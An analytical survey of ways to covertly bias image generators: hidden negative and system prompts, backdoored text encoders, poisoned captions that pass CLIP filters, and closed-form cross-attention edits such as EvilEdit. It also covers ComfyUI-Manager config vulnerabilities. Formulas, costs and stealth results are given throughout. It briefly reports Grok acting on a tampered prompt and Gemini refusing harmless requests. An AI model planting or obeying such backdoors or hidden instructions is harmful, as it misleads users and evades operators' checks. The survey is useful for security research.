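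Operators often add a standard negative prompt to every request, for example to discourage blurry pictures. An attacker who can edit that text could add "old person", which should make the people in the pictures younger on average. This attack needs no trigger and leaves the weights unchanged, and a log that records only what users typed would look normal. The size of the shift depends on the model. At a guidance scale of 1 there would be no shift, because the negative prompt's term, e_n, cancels out.

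Some newer models handle guidance differently. *Plug-and-Play Diffusion Distillation* (2024) describes the two predictions that Stable Diffusion makes at every step. FLUX.1-dev was trained to imitate guided results, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and makes one prediction. In its ordinary mode, it doesn't multiply the difference between two predictions, and it has no empty prompt for a negative prompt to replace. An extreme scale is an unfamiliar input, and its effect can't be calculated with the formula. Some fast models that need only a few steps run without guidance, so switching it on may be enough to damage their pictures.

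### Instructions that the user never sees

Many recent generators contain a language model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request. The system prompt is part of the configuration, so an attacker who can edit it can describe the slant they want in words. Some generators use the language model to rewrite the user's prompt. SANA1.5 and Qwen-Image use one as the text encoder, so the system prompt can affect the embedding without producing any new text that an operator could read.

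*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how these instructions affect the people in the pictures. It used 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail. The first level consists of 256 bare occupations, such as "a botanist". The second adds one demographic attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third also adds an activity. For the fourth, a language model expanded the occupation into a long description. Park and colleagues generated ten images per prompt with each of eight models, or 10,240 images per model.

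Another AI model then labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown. The bias score compares these labels with an even spread across the categories, and runs from 0 (even) to 1. It leaves out any attribute that the prompt specifies, so showing a man for "a male art teacher" doesn't count as bias.

Across all the prompts, removing the default system prompt lowered the score from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA1.5. These changes are small, and the labelling was imperfect. Park and colleagues report agreement between judges of 82% for one of the labelling models and 91% for another. But the direction of the change does seem real, because when the second labelling model repeated the comparison, removing the system prompt lowered the average score at all four levels of detail in both generators.

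Changing the instruction had a larger effect than removing it. Park and colleagues built a method, FairPro, in which the language model looks for likely stereotypes in each prompt and writes a new system prompt to counter them. They compared it with the alternatives on the bare occupations:

| System prompt | Qwen-Image bias score | SANA1.5 bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| None | 0.845 | 0.847 |
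| Fixed instruction to be fair | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| FairPro instruction, written for each prompt | 0.804 | 0.746 |

The fixed instruction made both models more biased, although the paper's discussion mentions the increase only for SANA1.5. An instruction can therefore have the opposite of its intended effect, which is a problem for attackers as well as developers. But an attacker with a copy of an open model can test different wordings privately.

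FairPro's success is the more useful evidence about tampering. Editing the instruction, with the weights unchanged, lowered SANA1.5's score on these prompts by 0.111. The model's result on a separate test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement barely changed, from 0.785 to 0.784. A quality check limited to objects and their arrangement would have missed a considerable change in who appeared in the pictures.

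Park and colleagues did not test a hostile instruction, such as one telling the language model to draw every engineer as an old man. Their score measures how uneven the pictures are, not whom they favour, so its changes can't be converted into the bias rates that Naseh and colleagues used for their bald president. A blunt hostile instruction might work much better than the careful ones they tested, because it names the attribute the attacker wants. It might also work poorly in a model that uses the instruction only as background for the embedding.

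Park and colleagues also argue that bias enters through the text, before the image model runs. They turned the intermediate representations of neutral prompts back into words and found many gendered terms. The demographic attributes in those words matched the generated images 64% of the time. This supports their argument only modestly, because some matches would occur by chance when most of the images show the same kind of person. They also found that generators with language models are more biased than older designs, but this is hard to attribute to the language model alone because the generators also differ in training data and many other ways.

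The long descriptions provide better evidence about systems that rewrite prompts. When a language model expanded the bare occupations, it sometimes added unrequested details, such as "his", "woman" or "late 40s". All six models for which Park and colleagues list scores by level were more biased on the long descriptions than on the bare occupations. The score for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has no system prompt, rose from 0.773 to 0.861. The rewriting model had no instruction to favour anyone, but an attacker who controlled its instructions could choose which details it added.

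### Gemini and Grok

A developer's own adjustments can substantially change what a deployed image service produces, as happened with Google's Gemini. In February 2024, the chatbot produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, as Gizmodo (2024) reports. Google stopped generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

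No attacker caused the Gemini errors, which Google explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players may not want them all to look alike, but it had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless prompts as sensitive.

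Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, does not explain whether this tuning was in the instructions, the weights or both, so the case is weak evidence about system prompts. It shows that a well-funded developer can release an image generator with a large, unwanted shift in its output without catching it. People noticed this shift because a Black Nazi soldier is plainly wrong, but a less obvious change, such as making a president bald, could go unnoticed.

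The clearest documented case of someone tampering with a system prompt comes from a text system, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

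xAI did not name the person responsible, but it said that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company promised new checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review and began to publish the prompts. That suggests an insider, though xAI's description of the incident doesn't prove it.

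Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* also describes an earlier incident, in February 2025, when Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made an unapproved change. After the May incident, xAI also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

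These accounts come from xAI, which had an obvious interest in blaming an individual, and the public can't inspect the company's internal logs. The basic claim is still credible, because a system prompt is a short text that applies to every conversation, so one edit can change a service for all users at once. The same would be true of an image service that adds a shared instruction to each prompt.

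Whoever edited Grok's prompt also did it badly, and the bot raised South Africa so often that users noticed and complained. Control failed in a similar way in July, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and xAI then removed a directive. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. Park and colleagues' fairness instruction fits that view, since it made the pictures less fair. Users might notice a clumsy hidden instruction in an image service in the same way, for example if it put the attacker's brand into a picture of a medieval battle.

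### Settings that decide what a server will install

Whoever changed Grok's prompt must have had access to xAI's systems. With ComfyUI, attackers could get in through the settings of the ComfyUI-Manager extension, which include a security level that restricts risky operations.

The security level matters because extensions run with ComfyUI's permissions. According to ComfyUI's documentation, unverified extensions could compromise the whole system. Lowering the level doesn't itself run any code, but it may let an attacker install an extension that changes the guidance scale, adds a hidden negative prompt or replaces the text encoder.

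CVE-2025-67303 exposed the Manager's settings files. Before version 3.38, the Manager kept them in a folder that ComfyUI's web interface could reach without proper access control. A remote attacker could read or change them without an account, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2422* (2026). The attacker could lower the security level, add a malicious source of extensions, or corrupt the snapshots, which are saved records of the system's state.

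OSV rates the severity at 7.5 out of 10. The rating includes a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality, even though attackers could read configuration files, according to the same record. Tencent, whose researcher found the flaw, describes a worse outcome in which an attacker runs code on the server, takes it over completely and steals private models. The rating seems to cover only the changed settings, not what an attacker could do with them afterwards.

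The two accounts also differ on who was exposed. Tencent says the flaw affected "out-of-the-box configurations", while OSV lists the default installation, which outsiders can't reach, as not affected. Tencent may mean a Manager with default settings on a server that outsiders can reach. OSV's version is more precise and fits how ComfyUI works. It rates the danger as high on servers open to the internet and moderate on those behind an intermediary server without proper access control.

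Attackers have tried to use this flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-67303* (2026), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, includes reports from the Shadowserver Foundation, which runs decoy servers. Its decoys recorded the first attempts on 16 May 2026 and the latest on 28 November, when there were six connections. The record lists the average for the preceding three months as zero, so attempts were probably rare. A connection to a decoy doesn't show that anyone took over a real server or altered its pictures. In January, when the flaw became public, CISA had recorded no exploitation.

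Version 3.38 of the Manager moved the settings to a folder that the web interface can't reach and raised any security level below "normal" to "normal". The protected folder depends on a feature added in ComfyUI 0.3.76. With an older ComfyUI, the new Manager switches to its strictest level and blocks all installations until the owner updates ComfyUI. This is inconvenient, but it keeps owners who updated only the Manager from wrongly assuming that the settings are protected.

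A legitimate user may also have lowered the security level. ComfyUI Wiki, a community site, tells users to set it to "weak" when the Manager blocks an extension they want, and recommends changing it back afterwards, which some users will forget to do. An administrator who finds the weak setting on a server therefore needs other evidence, such as a list of recently installed extensions, to determine whether an attacker changed it.

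### A line break that becomes a setting

The Manager still had to write to the file after it was moved, which left the file exposed to attacks through the Manager. NVD's *CVE-2026-22777 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes how such an attack could work. The entry dates from 10 January 2026, five days after the record for CVE-2025-67303.

The Manager stores its settings in a text file called `config.ini`, with one setting on each line. Some values come from web requests. The Manager didn't check whether a value contained a line break, so an attacker could send one value that occupied two lines. When the program next read the file, it treated the second line as a separate setting.

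A paper form has the same weakness if a clerk copies the answers into a ledger without reading them. A customer can answer "Name?" with "Ana", write "Discount: 50%" on the next line, and get a discount that nobody approved, even though the customer was allowed to fill in a name and the clerk was allowed to write in the ledger.

In the Manager's case, the attacker could add settings of their choice, including ones that weaken security. GCVE's *GHSA-562R-8445-54R2* (2026), which reproduces the original advisory, also rates this flaw at 7.5 and limits it to installations that accept remote connections. It mentions tampering with security settings and changes in the program's behaviour, but not code execution from the flaw alone. To gain full control, the attacker would again need a further step, such as installing a malicious extension under the weakened settings.

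Versions 3.39.2 and 4.0.5 fixed the flaw. The function that writes the file now removes line breaks and null characters (invisible characters that some programs treat as the end of a text) from every value. Owners who had updated to 3.38 because of the exposed folder were still vulnerable and had to update again.

The fixes protect the settings file, but extensions are separate programs in a separate folder. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that either update removes an extension an intruder has already installed. An owner whose server was open to the internet before the update therefore also has to check the installed extensions and workflows, since the intruder's code may still be there even if the security level is back at "normal".

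## How can a changed text encoder or an added module bias the images?

System prompts and negative prompts are readable text, so an administrator who opens the file can see what someone has added. An attacker can produce a similar bias slightly later in the pipeline, inside the text encoder or just after it, where the prompt has been converted to numbers and an administrator can't see the bias by reading them.

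The text encoder is a convenient target because it is stored in its own folder and the denoiser accepts any embedding it receives. If an altered encoder turns "dog" into the embedding for "cat", the denoiser generates a good image of a cat without raising an error, even if all of its own weights are unchanged.

The text encoder also used to be small. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a single text encoder, CLIP-L, with about 123 million weights, while its denoiser has roughly 860 million. (CLIP is a family of networks trained to match pictures with captions.) Some newer models have larger text encoders. The three in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium have 5.58 billion weights in total, more than its denoiser, but most of those weights belong to one encoder that an attacker can often leave unchanged.

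Many products, including image search tools, also use the same encoders. Developers usually install them without further training, which might otherwise erase an attacker's change.

### The Rickrolling attack

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, introduced backdoors in the text encoders of image generators. In their opening example, a prompt for boats on a lake produces an image of the singer Rick Astley because one "o" in the prompt is Cyrillic, which triggers the backdoor. The Cyrillic "o" looks the same as the Latin one on screen but has a different character code.

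The attack has two aims. A prompt with the trigger should get the embedding of the attacker's chosen description, and a prompt without it should keep the embedding it had before. The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, leaves one (E) unchanged as a reference and trains the other (Ẽ). Let v be a prompt, v⊕t the same prompt with the trigger, y the attacker's description and w an ordinary prompt. Training minimises L:

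L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v⊕t))

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

L = L_utility + β × L_backdoor

Here d is the negative cosine similarity, which is −1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight β was 0.1.

This produces a hidden change rather than a broken encoder, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the triggered prompts start with a similarity of 0.2 to the target. Before training, the two copies are identical, so L = −1 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = −1.02. An encoder that sent every prompt to the target would match the target perfectly on triggered prompts, but its ordinary prompts would have a similarity of about 0.2 to their old embeddings, and L would rise to −0.3. L reaches its lowest possible value, −1.1, only if the encoder sends triggered prompts to the target and keeps the original embeddings of all other prompts.

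The description y can be a fixed text, which replaces the user's whole request. It can also be the user's own prompt with one word replaced by an attribute, which is closer to forced bias because the rest of the request is kept. Struppek and colleagues used this second method to turn pictures black-and-white. They also made the word "male" a trigger that added attributes to the men in the pictures. Like the everyday words that Naseh and colleagues chose, "male" is a word users type without the attacker's help. A Cyrillic letter needs another source, such as a malicious tool that offers to improve prompts.

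To make the altered encoder, the attacker needs only a copy of the clean one and a collection of English sentences. The attacker must then get a victim to install it, perhaps from a lookalike website. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, inserting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single data-centre GPU.

Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors in one encoder. The standard image-quality score on ordinary captions did not get worse, and the encoder's accuracy on an image-classification test fell only slightly. When they moved the encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search tool without modifying it, the triggers retrieved pictures close to the attacker's descriptions.

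They measured how close the embeddings and images came to the target rather than reporting an attack success rate, because they thought a single rate described the behaviour of an image generator poorly. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with the bias rates that Naseh and colleagues measured for the bald president. Sometimes traces of the original request remained, and the attack could not apply some attributes to celebrities with a very distinctive appearance.

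### Models with several encoders

Stable Diffusion 3 combines the output of three text encoders: CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and the language model T5-XXL. If an attacker alters only one, the other two still encode the user's real request, which works against the attack. *Tuning Just Enough* used the Rickrolling method to find out how many encoders an attacker had to change, then repeated the attack with LoRA add-ons.

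| Attacker's aim | Encoders that had to change | Success, full retraining | Success, add-on only | Weights in the add-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 99% | 11.4 million |
| Replace a dog with another object | CLIP-G | 100% | 99% | 6.3 million |
| Change the visual style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% | 8.1 million |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 77% | 8.1 million |

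Altering only the two CLIP encoders successfully replaced the whole scene 70% of the time. Changing an action probably works less well because the action depends on both the text and how the denoiser arranges the figures.

The test sets were small (50 captions for the scene and style attacks), so differences of a point or two mean nothing, but the general result is convincing. The add-ons are also tiny. At two bytes per weight, the one that replaces dogs would take up about 13 megabytes, while the encoders themselves take up many gigabytes.

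*TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) edits an encoder's weights directly. According to *Tuning Just Enough*, the TWIST attack on one of FLUX's two encoders was enough to turn a dog into a cat. *Minimal, Local, and Robust* (2025) describes an even smaller change, a method for reducing bias that edits only the stored vector for a word. This changes 768 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2,048 in Stable Diffusion XL and 4,864 in FLUX. An attacker could use an edit of the same size to increase a bias instead.

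### Blending in a famous face

A cat in place of a dog is a visible mistake. Roh, Yuan and Mao (2024), in *FAMEBIAS*, tried something a user might accept, which was to keep the requested profession and change who appears in it. When a prompt contains a chosen word such as "chef", the attack replaces that word's embedding with a weighted sum:

e_new = α × e_person + β × e_trigger

With α set to 1.5 and β to 0.3, the public figure has five times the weight of the profession. The attack needs no training, but it requires control of the encoder's output, which an insider, the operator or the supplier of a tampered encoder would have.

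The test used Stable Diffusion 2 with eight public figures, ten professions and three wordings ("photo of", "portrait of" and "image of"). When asked about each of the 960 images, a vision-language model recognised the public figure in 53% of them and the profession in 65%.

For the attack to work as intended, both must appear in the same image, and the two averages don't show how often that happened. With rates of 53% and 65%, anywhere from 18% to 53% of the images could contain both. Some of the best results for the person failed this requirement. Every image of Narendra Modi as a doctor passed as Modi, but none passed as a doctor.

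The success rate also depended heavily on the person. Averaged over all professions and wordings, it was about 88% for Barack Obama, 14% for Kamala Harris and 3% for Shakira. The attack can only produce a face that the model has already learned well. Roh and colleagues suspect that politicians do better because they appear in more training images, and that the women were harder to insert because most of the professions were male-dominated.

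Roh and colleagues made only four images for each combination of person, profession and wording, so those rates can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The judging model also had trouble when the figure looked away from the camera. The results show that blending embeddings can work on an older model, but they are too rough to predict how often a particular attack would succeed. An attacker could also tune the two weights for one person and one word, which the researchers did not do.

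### Turning the shift up and down

A blend with fixed weights is hard to make subtle. Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating and Mitigating Generative Model Biases without Retraining*, add a setting for the strength of the change. They collect many captions that mention a dog and average their embeddings to get a centre, c_A. They do the same for cats to get c_B. A prompt's embedding X then becomes

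X_new = X + S × (c_B − c_A)

where S is the severity. At S = 0, nothing changes. The attacker must control the encoder's output, as in FameBias, but does not retrain anything. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and a separate CLIP model classified the pictures. These are the shares it assigned to the target class:

| Change | S = 0 | S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 1.5 | S = 2 | S = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
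| Dog to cat | 4.0% | 10.3% | 44.0% | 81.0% | 92.0% | 93.3% |
| Horse to deer | 2.0% | 4.0% | 18.0% | 59.5% | 87.0% | 99.0% |
| Bird to plane | 12.0% | 22.5% | 55.5% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Car to truck | 10.5% | 25.0% | 48.5% | 71.5% | 85.5% | 95.5% |

The severity controls the bias rate, but not in proportion. A severity of 0.5, which is half the distance between the two centres, has little effect, and most of the change comes between 0.5 and 2. An attacker who wanted a bias rate well below 100%, as Naseh and colleagues recommend for staying hidden, could choose a severity in that range.

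Vice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to forced bias, though their aim was to reduce a bias. Across 100 images for a prompt such as "a picture of a person", the clean model drew someone young 90% of the time. Shifting the embedding towards "old" with a severity of 0.3 reduced the share of young people to 53%. An attacker could use the same control to bias a balanced model. As a side effect, the share of people whom the classifier labelled white fell from 23% to 15%.

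They also built a backdoor in which bland words set the severity, from 0.5 for "photo" up to 1.25 for "view". They report an average success rate of 97.5% at a severity of 1, which looks far better than the figures in the table. But the backdoor uses a different formula:

X_new = X + S × ((c_B − c_A) − (X − c_A)) = X + S × (c_B − X)

Here c_A, the centre for the trigger word, cancels out. At S = 1, X cancels too, and the embedding is c_B. Nothing of the user's prompt is left, so requests for a dog on a beach in the rain and a dog on a sofa give the same embedding. The high success rate therefore comes from replacing the request rather than biasing it. Vice and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures follow the prompt less closely as the severity rises. At S = 0.75, where a quarter of the original embedding remains, success ranged from about 25% for deer to 93% for planes.

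### A module that affects every prompt

Particular words in the prompt trigger both FameBias and the graded backdoor. *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no trigger. It adds a small module between the encoder and the denoiser, which changes the mood of every picture.

To build it, a language model writes 200 neutral captions about people and then adds gloomy adjectives to each. Friends having a picnic become unruly friends having a chaotic picnic in an untidy park. Subtracting each neutral embedding from its gloomy version and averaging the differences gives a direction, v_diff, that stands for "more negative". The module then changes each user's embedding:

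v_new = v_user + a(v_user) ⊙ v_diff

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in v_diff is multiplied by its own factor. A small trained network computes these factors, a(v_user), from the prompt, so that each prompt gets more of the adjustments that suit it. In one picture a smile disappears, and in another the posture changes or the background gets shabbier.

Huang and colleagues say the attacker does not need the generator's weights. The attacker must, however, run prompts through the encoder beforehand and insert the module into the pipeline. An insider, a model supplier or the operator could insert it. An operator could also activate the module only for visitors from certain IP addresses, so tests from other addresses would not reveal the bias.

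In a test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a vision-language model compared 1,000 altered images with the originals made from the same prompt and starting noise, and rated 80.2% of the altered images more negative. It gave the same rating in 14.4% of comparisons between unaltered images, so the effect is about 66 percentage points. Adding negative adjectives to the prompt instead produced a higher rate, 89.1%, but changed the images much more. The standard score for how well an image matches its prompt barely changed, from 0.3633 to 0.3637.

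Huang and colleagues also showed 24 people pairs of pictures, one original and one altered. When asked which was more likely to contain an implanted bias, people chose the altered picture 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%. They chose the altered picture as more negative 67.3% of the time and the original 8.9%. So they noticed the difference in mood but didn't take it as a sign of tampering, even though they saw both versions, while real users would see only one. The study did not test whether gloomy pictures change people's opinions, although Huang and colleagues suggest that they might over time.

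The module also worked on newer designs, though the results are less certain. The share of pictures judged more negative rose from 10.8% to 91.2% on MUSE, which is not a diffusion model, and from 8.0% to 65.4% on FLUX.1-schnell. But on FLUX the share judged more positive also rose, from 21.2% to 34.4%. The judge almost never answered "the same" once the pictures differed at all, so part of the increase in negative judgments probably reflects the fact that the pictures changed, not that they became more negative.

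Stable Diffusion XL gave the weakest result. After the attack, the judge called 35.1% of pictures of people more negative and 33.4% more positive. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to make cheerful pictures, since the judge had answered "more positive" for 46.9% of the unaltered comparisons. But those comparisons used identical pictures, so the judge should have found no difference. The judge was unreliable here, and the SDXL results for people provide little evidence about whether the attack worked.

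### Prompts without the trigger

Most of these attacks are described as stealthy, which usually means that average scores on ordinary captions stay about the same. In *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, Chen and Zhu (2026) instead tested prompts that described the backdoor's own effect. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a Rickrolling backdoor that made pictures black-and-white when the trigger was present. When they asked for black-and-white pictures without the trigger, some came out in colour.

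A prompt's drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its clean and altered embeddings. For each style backdoor, drift was compared between 120 prompts about the attacker's target style and 120 matched prompts that used neutral words such as "photo". Average drift was 9.43 times as large near the target as away from it for the black-and-white backdoor, and 3.17 times as large for one that blurred pictures. For a backdoor that inserted a dog, it was only 1.50 times as large.

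The loss function helps to explain this. L_utility protects the prompts that appear in training, and few ordinary captions mention black-and-white photography. Meanwhile L_backdoor pulls all sorts of triggered prompts into that one region of the embedding space. Chen and Zhu write the drift near the target x₀ as

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + Jδ

where δ is a small change in the prompt's meaning and the matrix J describes how quickly the drift grows with it. The target itself barely moves, so the first term is small. But the backdoor makes J large, and requests that are close to the target without matching it exactly get pushed around.

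Images for black-and-white prompts also matched their text less well than before, a significant drop relative to the neutral prompts (p < 0.001). In the worst cases, the matching score fell by about a third. The dog backdoor had no significant overall effect (p = 0.83).

Without its trigger, a backdoored encoder behaves normally on the average caption but can misbehave on captions close to the attacker's target. This helps a tester find the backdoor if they can guess the target; otherwise, they would have to try a great many styles and subjects. A user who asks for a black-and-white picture and gets a colour one will probably blame the model and try again.

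The finding also doesn't apply to every attack in this group. FameBias and the graded backdoor act only when the prompt contains a trigger word, so they leave all other embeddings unchanged. The mood module changes every prompt, so it has no clean behaviour to preserve. Very small edits may also be safer for the attacker. Chen and Zhu tested a backdoor that trained only the embedding of a single placeholder word and found almost no damage to nearby prompts.

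These experiments did not test backdoors that change people's age, sex or ethnicity, and their Rickrolling results come from a model with one encoder. *Tuning Just Enough* found little loss of quality on ordinary prompts in Stable Diffusion 3, but it tested with general captions, which can miss this damage. Generators such as Qwen-Image, which use a large language model as the encoder, differ even more from the models in these experiments, so success against CLIP doesn't establish how well the same methods would work on them.

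## How can changes to the image-forming weights bias the images?

An attacker can also leave the text encoder alone and change the denoiser, which forms the picture. The encoder still turns "a president writing a letter" into the correct embedding, but the altered denoiser produces an image of something else. Checking only the encoder therefore won't reveal the attack.

The attacker can train the denoiser on pictures that contain the bias, or calculate new values for some of its weights directly.

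### Captions that leave something out

Fine-tuning requires pictures with captions. A crude attacker could caption pictures of cats "dog", but a filter that uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption would catch many of these pairs. LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, contains only pairs that score above 0.3.

Naseh and colleagues got past this kind of filter with captions that were true but incomplete. GPT-4 first wrote short prompts containing both trigger words and the bias, such as a bald president in a red tie writing a letter. It then expanded them into detailed prompts for Midjourney, a commercial image generator, which drew the pictures. The researchers removed the baldness and the tie from the captions and discarded pairs that scored below 0.3. About 78% of the pairs passed. (Their text puts this check after the words come out of the caption,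 but their algorithm puts it before. The order matters a little, since a shorter caption may match the picture less well.)

Each caption is accurate, so a person reviewing the pairs one at a time would find little wrong with them. The bias appears only in the set as a whole, where every president shown writing is bald.

An attacker would struggle to collect such pictures from the web. LAION-400M has 1,005 captions containing both "president" and "writing", but only one of the matching pictures shows a bald president in a red tie. The dataset has no picture of another target, Einstein writing in a top hat.

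For each bias, Naseh and colleagues used 400 poisoned pairs. They added 400 ordinary pairs for each trigger word on its own, to teach the model to draw an ordinary president when a prompt contains "president" without "writing". The poisoned pairs cost between $12.80 and $17.80, with $10 to $15 going to Midjourney and the rest to GPT-4. This excludes the computing time for fine-tuning, which an attacker avoids by planting the pictures where a developer will collect them.

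### How much the bias rises, and where it leaks

Each cell below gives the bias rate in the tampered model, followed by the rate in the clean one.

| Trigger words | Forced attribute | Model | Neither word | One word (average) | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, red tie | SDXL | 0% / 0% | 9.8% / 4.4% | 64.6% / 12.0% |
| Chinese, eating | Old | SDXL | 14.1% / 12.2% | 36.2% / 27.6% | 68.8% / 43.9% |
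| professor, cinematic | Female | SDXL | 7.0% / 6.4% | 48.8% / 15.3% | 68.5% / 8.6% |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | SD 2.0 | 6.8% / 6.8% | 21.7% / 19.9% | 50.2% / 13.5% |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | SD 2.0 | 7.7% / 7.3% | 32.6% / 13.2% | 80.8% / 18.2% |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | SD 2.0 | 4.5% / 3.5% | 9.9% / 6.6% | 47.4% / 6.9% |

Images from prompts with neither trigger word hardly change, so a tester who tries general prompts would see almost no sign of tampering. With only one trigger word, how much the bias leaks into the images depends on the target. "Professor" alone gave a woman in 59.7% of the tampered model's images, against 14.7% of the clean model's. "Einstein" alone gave a top hat in 13.4%, against 7.8%. One possible reason is that every picture of a professor has to show a person of some sex, while the model can leave out a hat. Naseh and colleagues leave the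 question of which triggers leak most to future work, but they found that more ordinary pairs reduced the leakage.

An outsider who plants pictures on the web can't control what else the developer trains on. To simulate this, Naseh and colleagues mixed the 400 poisoned pairs into training sets of up to 200,000 pairs. The bias rate stayed well above the clean model's even in the largest set, where 0.2% of the pairs were poisoned.

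This is good evidence about fine-tuning but weaker evidence about models trained from scratch on billions of pictures, which the experiment did not test. The overall percentage of poisoned pairs may also be the wrong measure. If the model learns about writing presidents mostly from captions that contain both words, 400 poisoned pairs would be a large share of the relevant examples even in LAION-400M.

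The bias also survived further training. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned the models with the doctor and Einstein backdoors again on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pairs. More clean pairs lowered the bias rate, but it always stayed above the clean model's. A company that downloads a tampered model and fine-tunes it on its own pictures therefore shouldn't assume that this removes the bias.

### Training only part of the denoiser

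Training all the weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoiser takes a large GPU, but Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *BadBlocks* that an attacker can freeze nearly all of them. The denoiser is a UNet, which compresses the latent and then expands it in a series of upsampling blocks. The researchers trained only selected layers in those blocks, which contain 18 million weights, about 1.7% of the 1,066 million in the whole model.

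BadBlocks took 1.4 hours and 5.6 gigabytes of GPU memory for one pass through 20,000 training samples, and would need about seven hours for five passes. BadT2I, an older attack that trains the whole UNet, took 7.5 hours and 18.5 gigabytes on the same card. Wu and colleagues also ran BadBlocks on consumer cards, including a 12-gigabyte RTX 3060, so an attacker could run it at home.

They then tested which layers the backdoor depends on. Training only one kind of layer did not work. Training the normalisation and transformer layers together worked but made the images worse. Training the ResNet layers as well preserved image quality. Training more blocks did not reliably strengthen the backdoor and could weaken it. *STEDiff* also reports redundancy in backdoor attacks on diffusion models, which supports the general finding that an attacker can skip much of the work.

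The success rates were above 99.8% on all three models tested, but Wu and colleagues measured how closely the output resembled a chosen target picture. Producing that picture replaces the user's request rather than biasing the result. They did not test whether training the same few layers could make presidents bald without changing the rest of the scene.

BadBlocks also needed a higher proportion of poisoned examples. Below 10%, the model still drew the target but had trouble doing so in high resolution. Naseh and colleagues needed only 0.2%, probably because adding a tie is easier than reproducing a particular picture. BadBlocks would be of little use to an attacker who can only plant a few pictures on the web, since it also requires control over which layers the developer trains.

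### Editing the matrices that connect text to image

An attacker who has the weights can bias the model without any training images by editing its cross-attention layers, the part of the denoiser where the prompt influences the image.

At each cross-attention layer, every location in the latent produces a query, a vector representing what the picture contains there so far. Every token in the prompt (a word or piece of a word) produces two vectors, a key and a value. For each location, the layer compares the query with all the keys, gives more weight to tokens whose keys match well, and passes on the weighted sum of the values. Where a cat's face is forming, the layer typically gives a lot of weight to the token "cat", so that token's value contributes heavily to the result.

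The model computes the keys and values by multiplying the token's embedding c by two matrices of learned weights, so K = W_k c and V = W_v c. *REDEditing* (2025), a later attack of this type, treats these matrices as where the model stores its associations between words and visual features. If an attacker changes them so that "cat" produces the key and value that "zebra" used to produce, the rest of the denoiser receives the information for a zebra and draws one.

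Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, calculate the change with a least-squares formula. Let W be one of the original matrices, W* the edited one, c_tr the embedding of the trigger and c_ta the embedding of the target. They choose the W* that minimises

‖W\*c_tr − Wc_ta‖² + λ‖W\* − W‖²

The first term is small when the edited matrix treats the trigger as the original treated the target. The second is the sum of the squared changes to the matrix's entries, and the penalty λ sets how much those changes count. This problem has an exact solution, so no training is necessary:

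W\* = (W c_ta c_trᵀ + λW)(c_tr c_trᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The attacker applies the formula once to each key matrix and each value matrix.

### A small example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, the trigger is (1, 0), the target is (0, 1) and λ is 0.1. The first bracket is then a matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The second has rows (1.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second divides its first column by 1.1 and its second column by 0.1. The edited matrix has rows (0.09, 0) and (0.91, 1).

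This matrix sends the trigger (1, 0) to about (0.09, 0.91), which is close to the target. It sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), exactly as before. An unrelated prompt can survive the edit for the same reason. Rearranging the solution gives the effect on any embedding x:

W\*x = Wx + [(c_tr · x) / (λ + ‖c_tr‖²)] × W(c_ta − c_tr)

The dot product c_tr · x measures how much x has in common with the trigger. If the two are at right angles, the product is zero and x doesn't change. The larger the product, the further x moves toward the target.

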